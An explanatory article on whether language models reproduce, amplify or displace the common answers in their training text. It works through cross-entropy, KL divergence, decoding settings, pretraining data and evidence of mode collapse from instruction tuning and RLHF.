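# Whether Language Models Inherit a Bias Toward the Common Answers in Their Training Text

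## How a language model comes to have a most likely answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for everything that could come next, and a separate procedure uses those probabilities to pick the continuation. The model learns the probabilities from a very large body of human writing, where a few explanations, arguments and turns of phrase make up most of what people write on most subjects. Researchers disagree about whether a model reproduces this unevenness, exaggerates it, or favours answers that are not the common ones among people. This matters to anyone who uses a chatbot to explain or draft something, and to researchers who now use models to simulate the opinions of survey respondents.

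### Training on the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Its output is this whole set of probabilities, and choosing one token from it is a separate decision, which is why Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against the common phrase "predict the next best word".

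At every position in the training text, the training program computes a penalty from the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability nears 0. The average penalty over the training text is called the cross-entropy loss. Training lowers this loss through a very long series of small adjustments to the model's parameters (its internal numbers, often many billions of them).

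Suppose a question occurs many times in the training text, followed by "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. If the model gives "yes" probability q, its average penalty on that question is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). The penalty is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.61 at q = 0.7, 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 1.39 at q = 0.99. It is lowest at exactly q = 0.7, the proportion of "yes" answers in the text.

The logarithmic penalty used in training scores the probabilities a model states, so a model that overstates the probability of the more common answer receives a large penalty whenever the other answer turns up. Only the true probabilities give the best expected score, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. If training counted correct guesses instead, the model would learn to always choose the more common answer. When 70% of the answers are "yes", someone who always guesses "yes" is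 right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses "yes" at random in 70% of cases is right only 58% of the time.

This result describes an ideal case. As Aboulalaâ notes, in general no setting of the parameters will reproduce the true distribution, and training may not find even the best setting. The proportions are also of passages rather than people, so if a tenth of the population writes most of the posts on a subject, that tenth's opinion gets most of the probability. A continuation with a high probability is typical of the text, but it may not be true.

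### The two directions of KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same answers it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The cross-entropy loss equals the divergence of the data (P) from the model (Q), plus a constant that depends only on the data. In the example above, a model at 90/10 has a loss of 0.76 against a minimum of 0.61, and the difference of 0.15 is the divergence.

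Putting the model first in the same comparison gives 0.12, a small change, but the two directions differ much more at the extreme. For a model that answers "yes" every time, the forward divergence, with the data first, is infinite because the model gives zero probability to an answer that does occur. The reverse divergence is only 0.36 because it weights each answer by the model's probability, so an answer the model never gives adds nothing to the sum.

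Textbooks therefore describe forward fits as mass-covering and reverse fits as mode-seeking, where the mode is the single most likely answer. The difference appears when a model is too simple to match its target. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) describes the standard case, in which a single bell curve is fitted to a target with two separate peaks. The forward fit centres the curve between the peaks and widens it to cover both. The reverse fit settles on one peak and misses the other. If the peaks differ in size, the best reverse fit settles on the largest peak. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that a fit confined to one of a mixture's separate components has a reverse divergence of −log π, where π is that component's share, so a larger share gives a lower divergence. For the 70/30 question, the divergence is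 0.36 for "yes" and 1.20 for "no".

A model flexible enough to match its target brings both the forward and the reverse divergence to zero, so the direction alone does not create a preference for the mode. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that training a chatbot on example answers minimises a forward divergence, while reinforcement learning (training on rewards for the model's own outputs), in its usual form, minimises a reverse one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the target itself can cause narrowing. Under common settings, the reward defines a target concentrated on one kind of answer, so a model that fits it perfectly will give a narrow range of answers.

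### From probabilities to words

After the model computes a probability for each possible next token, a decoding procedure picks one. Pure sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so if "yes" has a probability of 70% and "no" has 30%, the model answers "yes" about 70 times out of 100. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so even a model that has perfectly learned the proportions in its training text will give only the most common answer.

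Temperature lies between these two. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.7 becomes 0.49 and 0.3 becomes 0.09. After rescaling, the 70/30 split becomes 84/16. At T = 0.6, which Aboulalaâ gives as the setting of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's web interface, the split is 80/20. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, so T = 1.5 gives 64/36.

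Top-p or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, usually between 0.9 and 0.95, and discards the rest. This helps to keep out implausible tokens. If they hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. But top-p also removes good answers that are rare. If four answers have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%, a threshold of 0.95 removes the last one. Applying a temperature of 0.5 first changes the probabilities to about 82%, 14%, 3% and 0.2%, so top-p removes the third answer as well. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) points out that the order of the two operations matters in general, because temperature changes the probabilities that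 top-p uses.

It is often unknown how much of this applies to a given chatbot. According to Aboulalaâ, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google default to a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and several leading models now reject any other value. The companies do not disclose the settings of their chat products.

A longer text can be the most likely answer and still rarely appear. If the leading token has a probability of 0.45 at each of seven steps, sampling will produce that exact sequence only about once in 270 attempts, even if no other sequence is more likely. Counting identical strings is therefore of little use for essays or stories, so researchers have to group texts by meaning or measure how similar they are.

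### The stages of training

A chatbot goes through several rounds of training. The first uses only next-token prediction and produces a base model. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, since one question often follows another in text. The base models in *Olmo 3* (2025), a model family with an openly documented recipe, go through general pretraining, then a "midtraining" stage and another for long documents, so even a base model is not a plain copy of the web.

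Post-training is all the training that follows the base model, and it usually begins with instruction tuning. This applies the same loss to example requests and answers, normally counting only the tokens of the answers. The ideal solution again gives probabilities proportional to frequencies, but now to those in the example answers. Lambert says these answers now work best on most tasks when they are largely synthetic, meaning written by other models.

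Preference optimisation comes next, using judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict these judgements and supplies a reward, whereas direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs. Both normally use a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point, so at the optimum the reward reweights the probabilities the model already had. The judgements don't have to come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, the developers simply treated a large model's answer as better and a much smaller model's answer as worse.

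The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to math problems, and rewards the correct ones. Olmo 3 and the related Tülu 3 follow the order given here, but other recipes differ. For R1, DeepSeek returned to supervised training between two rounds of reinforcement learning. Lambert describes newer models whose developers train around ten specialist models and merge them into one.

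### Four meanings of the bias

The claim that a model "inherits a bias toward the centre" can mean at least four things. Suppose 70% of people answer "yes" and 30% answer "no" when a survey asks whether a city should close its main street to cars, and a model is asked the same question 100 times. If about 70 of its answers are "yes", the model shows proportional reproduction, in which the majority view dominates because it dominates among people. If 90 are "yes", the model shows amplification. If all 100 are "yes", the amplification has become mode collapse, a strong concentration on one or a few answers where several are acceptable. If only 20 are "yes", the model shows displacement, a concentration on the less common answer.

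Averaging is possible only when a question has a middle answer. Suppose that people rate a policy from 1 to 5, and that 60% choose 1 and 40% choose 5. A model that answers 3 has given the middle of the scale, which nobody chose. Strictly, this is also a case of concentrating on an answer that is not the most common, but it is worth naming separately because a 3 wrongly appears moderate and representative.

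Ideal next-token training leads only to the first of the four. It does not push a model toward averaging, because the loss treats "1", "3" and "5" as separate tokens and does not depend on 3 being between the other two. If models do average, the cause must be an imperfect fit, the text itself or a later stage of training.

Whether a model amplifies the majority answer also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose 70% of people favour closing a street, but 90% of the text about the closure supports it. A model that answers "yes" 90% of the time when asked about it reproduces the proportion in its training text but amplifies the majority among people.

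### Measures of spread and distance

Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how widely a distribution spreads over its possible answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. The 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.61 in natural logarithms. The exponential of entropy is easier to interpret. It is called the effective number, and it is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy. The effective number is 1.84 for a 70/30 split and 1.38 for a 90/10 split. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) applies it to the distinct claims that models make about a topic, so a model with twice the effective number is in effect twice as diverse. A variant, 1/Σp², gives more weight to the common answers and is 1.72 for the 70/30 split. *A Note on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (2026) uses both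 measures because a gap between them indicates a long tail of rare answers.

Checking whether a model and people favor the same answers requires a distance between their two distributions, because entropy and the effective number don't depend on which answer is the common one. Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Wasserstein distance also counts how far along the scale each answer would have to move. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers it for rating scales, arguing that KL divergence treats a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" as no better than a shift to "strongly disagree". Dividing the Wasserstein distance by the length of the scale (4 steps on a five-point scale) gives a value between 0 and 1. Some studies subtract this value from 1 and report the result as an alignment score, as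 *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) does, following Santurkar and colleagues (2023).

For the five-point question, with people at 60% on 1 and 40% on 5, the measures come out as follows.

| Model's answers | Effective number | Wasserstein distance (0 to 1) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: 60% on 1, 40% on 5 | 1.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Amplification: 80% on 1, 20% on 5 | 1.65 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
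| Displacement: 20% on 1, 80% on 5 | 1.65 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Averaging: 100% on 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Random: 20% on each point | 5.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Amplification and displacement have the same effective number, although they favour opposite answers. A model that answers at random does as well on Wasserstein distance as one that moderately amplifies the majority, even though 60% of the random model's answers are ones that nobody gave. In practice, too, a model's apparent accuracy can depend on the measure. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the simulated survey answers of three base models with a uniform guess. The models beat the guess in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 of 21 on total variation.

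Free text has no fixed list of answers to count, so researchers commonly convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compare two texts by taking the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. A cosine similarity of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and a high average over many pairs of answers indicates that a model keeps writing much the same thing. The score depends on the program that makes the embeddings, and it can be high for two essays that share a subject but disagree about it.

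## The view that the bias comes from the training text

One view is that models learn to concentrate on common answers during pretraining, before any tuning on instructions or rewards. Rios-Sialer (2026) says in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that models mainly amplify the dominant patterns in their data, and that post-training then narrows their answers further. But ideal next-token training would only reproduce the proportions in the text. A defender of this view therefore has to show either that the text is more concentrated on common answers than human opinion is, or that real training departs from the ideal in a way that favours common answers.

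### Rare and frequent facts

Real training does fall short where examples are scarce. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a factual question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the paper presents this relationship as causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimates that the models of 2022 would have had to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with little support in the data.

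*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) tested a model from the OLMo family, to which Olmo 3 also belongs, at six points in its pretraining. The link between a fact's frequency and correct recall appeared early and grew stronger. Frequency is also linked to how a model stores a relation, such as the one between countries and their capitals. According to *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), a simple linear form of the relation consistently appears once its terms have occurred together about 1,000 times in the training data of OLMo 7B. The figure is about 2,000 for GPT-J, another open model, and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo 1B. It makes no difference whether the occurrences come early or late in training.

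If something similar holds for explanations, a model could amplify the common ones. Suppose 9,000 passages attribute a war to one cause and 300 attribute it to another. A model that matched these proportions would name the second cause about 3% of the time, but a model that needed 1,000 passages to learn a cause would never name the second one.

These findings about facts may not apply to explanations, though. The studies mostly ask questions with one right answer, and a model that cannot recall an obscure birthday is not choosing a common answer over a rare one. Even for facts, frequency does not fully determine what a model recalls. *LMEnt* (2025) checked a small model every 20,000 training steps and found that it recalled frequent facts better overall. Between checks, however, the model forgot about 5% of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times in that interval and learned 8%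 of those that had appeared ten times or fewer.

### Shared web text

Different firms train their models on much of the same text, most of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that text derived from Common Crawl makes up over 80% of the training text of both GPT-3 and Llama. The figure for the main pretraining mix in *Olmo 3* is 76%. If models' bias toward certain answers comes from pretraining, this overlap would help explain why models from different firms give similar answers.

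*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known early argument that this text is itself lopsided. It argues that the dominant viewpoint is more likely to end up in the training data because of who writes online, which pages crawlers find, and how developers filter them. GPT-2's developers gathered pages by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Crawlers also find well-linked sites more easily than, for example, the blogs where some older people discuss ageism. GPT-3's developers then filtered the crawled pages with a classifier that kept those resembling Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and books. The makers of another corpus discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex, which would also remove pages from LGBTQ communities.

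Bender and colleagues held that white supremacist and misogynistic views take up a larger share of the training data than of the population, so "dominant" here does not mean "most common". Their evidence is about how developers collect data, and they noted that nobody had measured what else GPT-3's filter removed.

Newer pipelines change the proportions again. Olmo 3's developers deleted exact copies of web documents, which made up 67% of the pool at that point. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes removing lines that recur more than six times within a batch of 30 million documents, and reducing the share of over-represented subjects such as arts and entertainment. Removing repeated text reduces the share of passages that people copy word for word, but not of ideas that thousands of people express in their own words. Quality filtering can also increase the share of a particular kind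 of writing. For example, Olmo 3's developers repeated their highest-rated web pages up to seven times. How often an explanation appears online is therefore a poor guide to how often it appears in training.

### Metaphors before and after instruction tuning

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested more directly whether chatbots' answers are already narrow before post-training. They began with two models from each of the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 families, whose developers release a copy after every stage of training. Each copy answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. An earlier study of 25 models had found that these requests draw similar answers.

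The average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same request was already between 0.71 and 0.81 after instruction tuning, and between 0.81 and 0.84 by the end of post-training. The requests with the most uniform answers after instruction tuning were largely the same ones at the end. In the paper's printed samples, all four models compared time to a river at every stage. The later stages did increase the similarity, especially in the Tülu models, where it rose by 0.10 and 0.08. The comparison leaves out the base models, which need specially written prompts, so it doesn't show whether instruction tuning created the similarity or whether the base models already had it.

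To separate these possibilities, Fortier and colleagues tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on a small, controlled set of examples. The set held 950 general requests and answers, none involving metaphors, plus 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [vehicle]", where the vehicle is the image that stands for the topic. The 30 metaphors avoided the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and any images that might steer the model's answers on those topics.

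The tuned model still favoured certain images. In 100 samples per topic, it most often described time as a river, nostalgia as a photograph, doubt as a shadow and language as a map, while its images for hope varied more. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of the samples. This was partly due to sampling with a top-p of 0.9. Without top-p, the average fell to 30%, but the same images were still the most common. The paper's strongest evidence is that the tuning data did not contain these pairings, so the model must have acquired them in pretraining.

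The next experiment added one metaphor per topic to the tuning data. When the metaphor used the image the model already favoured, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of samples, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most frequent image, that image reached only 1% to 12%. Food metaphors did not take hold at all. After training on an example that called time a sandwich, the model still called time a river. The model saw each example 14 times, because the training program went through the data that many times. For time, the researchers also tried including several copies of the example, and the sandwich took hold once the data contained five to seven. The main experiments trained only a small add-on to the model, but a rerun that adjusted all of the model's parameters gave the same pattern.

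Finally, Fortier and colleagues prompted three base models without tuning them. The prompt "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" on its own produced widely varied continuations. Adding "Sure! Happy to help." before it narrowed the answers sharply. The table gives each base model's most common image with this opening, and that image's share of 100 samples. The last column gives the most common image for Llama after tuning on the format.

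| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B base | Olmo 3 7B base | Qwen3 8B base | Llama 3.1 8B after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% | river |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% | photograph |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% | shadow |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% | map |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% | compass |

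Time is by far the most extreme topic. For the other four, the most common image appears in between 16% and 56% of samples, which is a clear preference but usually not a collapse onto one answer. The contrast with the plain prompt is also hard to measure exactly, because its continuations often do not follow the "[topic] is a [vehicle]" form, so the program that extracts the images sometimes fails to identify one.

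### From a favourite answer to a common one

Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can reveal and amplify a concentration but cannot introduce one. The claim that it cannot introduce one is too strong, because seven copies of the sandwich metaphor, less than 1% of the tuning set, were enough to do so. Commercial instruction sets are far larger and may well contain many metaphors about time. Even one example can also break up an existing favourite without creating a new one. In the rerun that adjusted all the parameters, a single example comparing nostalgia to a cupcake cut the share of "photograph" from 79% to 32%, although no cupcake appeared in the output.

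It is also unclear how far tuning "reveals" a specific association from pretraining. Llama's most common image changed between the prompted base model and the tuned model for three of the five topics. "Thief", the most common image for time in Olmo 3 and Qwen3, ranked only sixth in the tuned Llama. These results better fit the more modest view that pretraining leaves a model with several strong associations, and that the prompt or the tuning data affects which one appears most often.

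The researchers' variations support this reading. They gave Llama's base model three example metaphors before asking about time. With well-worn examples, 82% of the answers were "river" and 17% "thief". With less conventional examples, such as a library or a kettle, "river" fell to 27% and "thief" to 2%, and the rest were spread over 26 other images. With examples about nature, the model's answers on the five topics included mist, seeds and fog. A base model can evidently produce clichés or avoid them, depending on which kind of text the prompt resembles. This is to be expected of a program that continues text, and it makes "the base model's preference" hard to define without specifying a prompt.

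The largest gap in the evidence is whether the bias follows the frequency of answers in the pretraining text. Fortier and colleagues did not analyse the pretraining corpora. They mention a preliminary check in which frequency in the corpus could not by itself predict which answers the models converge on, but they give no figures. Their experiments support the claim that much of the concentration originates in pretraining, but they do not show that models concentrate on the most common answer in the text. Nobody has shown, for example, that models favour "river" because people write it most, and some of the favourites could be cases of displacement. Fortier and colleagues suggest that convergence may follow from the training objective, but the objective alone would not produce it.

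The evidence is also narrow. The main tests cover five topics and a literary task with many stock images, and all the tuning experiments use one 8-billion-parameter model. The results might be different for explanations of a war or opinions about a tax.

### Chatbot writing in the pretraining data

The base-model results have another possible explanation. The opening "Sure! Happy to help." is typical of chatbots, and recent base models may have trained on text that chatbots wrote. If so, the opening could lead a base model to imitate an earlier chatbot whose answers had already narrowed. The narrowness would still come from the training text, but it would originate in the post-training of other models, so we could infer little from it about human writing.

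Documented exposure to chatbot text differs a good deal between the three models and is lowest for Llama 3.1. Its training data run to the end of 2023, and Meta's description of them mentions no added chatbot conversations. However, Meta used an older chatbot, Llama 2, to rate the quality of web documents and trained filters on those ratings, so a chatbot had some influence on which documents were included.

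Some chatbot text would have entered Llama's training data with the web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the errors of AI detectors. They estimate that the share of pages with AI-written or AI-edited text was near zero before 2022, rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and reached about 24% in August 2026. At that rate, the share would be about four points higher in a crawl from the end of 2023 than in one from February 2023. Most of Llama's web text would still be human-written, but a small amount of chatbot text could strongly affect how Llama continues an opening that is rare in other text.

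Olmo 3's exposure was much greater. Its web data run to the end of 2024, and its developers trained their quality filter partly on chatbot conversations as examples of good text, so the filter favours pages that resemble them. The developers label more than half of the 100 billion midtraining tokens as synthetic. The midtraining data include about 1.1 billion tokens from Tülu 3's instruction-tuning data, as well as reasoning written by Google's Gemini and other models. The Olmo 3 base model is therefore not strictly a model from before instruction tuning.

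The same is true of Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), earlier Qwen models wrote trillions of its 36 trillion pretraining tokens, including instructions and question-and-answer text. Fortier and colleagues noticed that Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other models to converge, and they suggest that exposure to this kind of text may be why. The practice is not unusual; the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's Trinity Large model, most of them rephrased web pages.

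Some evidence suggests that the bias comes from human writing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a direction in the internal activity of the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to behaving as an assistant. Pushing the base versions along this direction tended to make them complete sentences about themselves as helpful kinds of people would. On this account, an obliging opening may lead a model to produce text like that of obliging humans, and the association with AI comes later. But both models date from 2024, so their training data could also contain chatbot text. The results with well-worn example metaphors are also relevant, because "river" and "thief" appeared without any assistant-style opening.

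Of the three base models, Llama therefore offers the best evidence that the concentration comes from human writing, and Olmo 3 and Qwen3 add little. A base model trained on text from before chatbots spread would make a cleaner test. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes the training data of OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of other models' output, and notes that nobody can rule out such output in the training data of newer base models such as Llama. Fortier and colleagues did not test davinci-002.

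## The view that training on ratings and rewards adds the bias

A second view is that post-training causes most of the bias. On this view, a base model has a broad range of answers, and later training on ratings and rewards narrows it. The training text may be lopsided too, but the argument doesn't depend on that, because the standard post-training objective can turn a slight preference among raters into a near-certainty in the model. The evidence consists of early, rather messy observations, several derivations and a few direct tests.

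### Random numbers and wedding parties

The term "mode collapse" comes from research on image generators that learned to produce only a few kinds of picture. Janus (2022), a pseudonymous researcher then at the company Conjecture, applied it to language models in *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Janus compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When Janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that the question has no single answer. Many of the tokens in its replies had probabilities above 99%. When Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

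Sharpening the base model's probabilities would not produce this result, because it would keep the answers in the same order and 42 should have stayed on top. Instead, the two models' orders of preference appeared to be uncorrelated. A higher temperature should also have reversed any sharpening, but at 1.4 the reply about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense before the stock phrases lost their lead. The preference for 97 therefore looks more like a replacement of the base model's preference than an amplification of it. Janus noted that text-davinci-002 probably descended from a different base model, code-davinci-002, but that model's random numbers were much like davinci's.

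The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Later that month, in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), Janus reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI then disclosed that it had used supervised training on answers that people had written and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. According to a comment on the update, Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, without specifying how OpenAI had trained them. If some were RLHF models with narrow answers, supervised training could have copied the narrowness.

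*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a follow-up from Conjecture, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and did not find the collapse to 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned models. One commenter objected that the entropy of a single token can miss the narrowness of a longer text, and found that text-davinci-003 persisted much more than text-davinci-002 in writing one kind of poem. Janus's post includes an anecdote that illustrates the objection. Paul Christiano recalled that OpenAI once trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and that its stories then ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Each word in such a story could be hard to predict even though the ending is predictable.

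These observations show that some kinds of post-training can drastically narrow a model's answers, but not that RLHF does so more than supervised tuning.

### The target of training with a KL penalty

The theoretical argument begins with what RLHF would produce if it worked perfectly. In its usual form, RLHF maximises

E[r(y)] − β D(π‖π_ref),

where y is an answer, r(y) is its reward, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this stage. The average E runs over the answers that π itself produces. The number β sets the strength of the KL penalty for departing from the reference. A little algebra turns this objective into

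−β D(π‖π*) + a constant, with π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The divergence is smallest when the two distributions agree, so the best possible model is π* itself. The target thus starts from the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. DPO has the same optimum.

When the rewards come from human comparisons, developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry rule, under which the odds that a rater prefers answer A to answer B are exp(r(A) − r(B)). A reward gap of 0.85 therefore corresponds to a 70% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 1.39 to an 80% chance.

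### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the ratings themselves favour common answers. They cite psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. From this they predict a typicality bias, a tendency of raters to prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers. They use the log-probability that a base model gives an answer as a measure of its familiarity, because a base model learns from an enormous amount of text. The reward then has two parts:

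r(y) = q(y) + α log π_ref(y).

Here q(y) is the answer's true quality, and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. (The paper adds a noise term that depends only on the request, so it cancels out.) Dividing the reward by β and taking the exponential gives exp(q(y)/β) × π_ref(y)^(α/β). The target multiplies this by π_ref(y) once more, so

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(q(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

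If α is zero, γ is 1 and familiarity has no effect. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Among answers of equal quality, exp(q(y)/β) is the same and drops out, which leaves the reference probabilities raised to the power γ. Suppose the reference model gives three equally good answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
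| γ = 2 (α equal to β) | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| γ = 5 (α four times β) | 97% | 3% | 0.01% |

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, but on whole answers rather than one token at a time. Because γ depends on the ratio of α to β, weakening the KL penalty narrows the range of answers further, even if the raters' bias stays the same.

The result depends on the assumption that the answers are equally good. Answer C would be as likely as answer A if its true quality were higher by (α + β) ln 6. If α and β are both 0.1, this gap is 0.36, and 59% of raters without a typicality bias would prefer C. A modest advantage in quality can therefore cancel the effect, so the result applies mainly to answers of nearly equal quality. Zhang and colleagues have jokes and stories in mind. The result would also apply to two equally sound explanations of an event, but raters may not often see explanations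 as equally sound.

### A test on human ratings

To test whether raters have this bias, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request, where both answers had the same correctness score. They computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM-4.5. They then used a regression based on the Bradley–Terry rule to estimate how well the difference in log-probability predicts which answer got the higher helpfulness score.

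The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. If one answer in a pair was more typical by one standard deviation, its odds of being the more helpful one were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high. The estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49 with all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness.

The 0.57 from the regression has to be converted before it goes into the formula for γ, because the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer and the regression uses the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so the matching α is 0.0057 and γ is only 1.06 at β = 0.1. Without the conversion, γ would be 6.7. The bias could still matter for such answers, because the log-probabilities of long texts differ by large amounts. If an answer is one standard deviation more typical than its rival, the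 target at β = 0.1 multiplies its probability relative to the rival's by about 33 (1.42 to the tenth power), on top of any lead it already had in the reference model.

The test also can't fully separate bias from good judgement. Two answers with the same correctness score may differ in clarity or organisation, and clear prose may well be easier for a base model to predict. In that case, some of the raters' "bias" would be a reasonable preference. The regressions did not adjust for length either, although reward models are known to score longer answers higher.

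Zhang and colleagues also ran a broader check with five smaller base models and 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The base models gave a higher probability to the answer that raters preferred in 52% to 62% of pairs, against 50% by chance. This evidence is weaker because the check did not hold answer quality constant. GPT-4 supplied the ratings for one dataset, UltraFeedback, where agreement was 58% to 60%, no lower than for most of the human ratings. Human psychology cannot directly explain GPT-4's preferences, though GPT-4 may have learned them from people.

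Reward models may also favour text that resembles the output of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' scores correlate with how likely an answer is under certain Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, relative to a panel of other models. These three families are heavily represented in popular preference datasets, and the paper suggests that reward models learn to reward their recognisable styles. Training on such rewards would favour typical chatbot prose, which may differ from how most people write.

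### Small differences in reward

Raters need not have any typicality bias for the target to be narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues show this by comparing two answers under the same objective. The constant Z cancels, which leaves

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

If the reference model gives A and B the same probability, only the gap between their rewards matters, and its effect is exponential. A gap of 0.1 makes A 2.7 times as likely as B at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, the factor is about 10^43. A reward model will rarely give two equally good jokes exactly the same score, so with a weak penalty almost all the probability goes to whichever joke happens to score higher.

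If the rewards are exactly equal, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This case is common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. Three correct solutions at 60%, 30% and 10% would keep those proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues still count this as a cause of collapse, because they want a target that gives a high probability to every good answer, and they propose rescaling the rewards to get one. By the standard of proportional reproduction, however, the target adds no bias, though it leaves the reference model's existing bias uncorrected.

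In this account, typicality bias favours the more common answer when two answers are otherwise equally good. In the example with α and β both at 0.1, A is twice as likely as B in the reference model, so its reward is higher by 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. Dividing this gap by β and taking the exponential gives a factor of 2, which multiplies the original ratio of 2 and makes A four times as likely as B.

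The same formula can also favour a less common answer if that answer has a higher reward and the penalty is weak enough. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the better one was about 6.7 times less likely under the reference model. The formula predicts that the better answer becomes the more likely one once β, the strength of the penalty, falls below 0.132. In the simulation, the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

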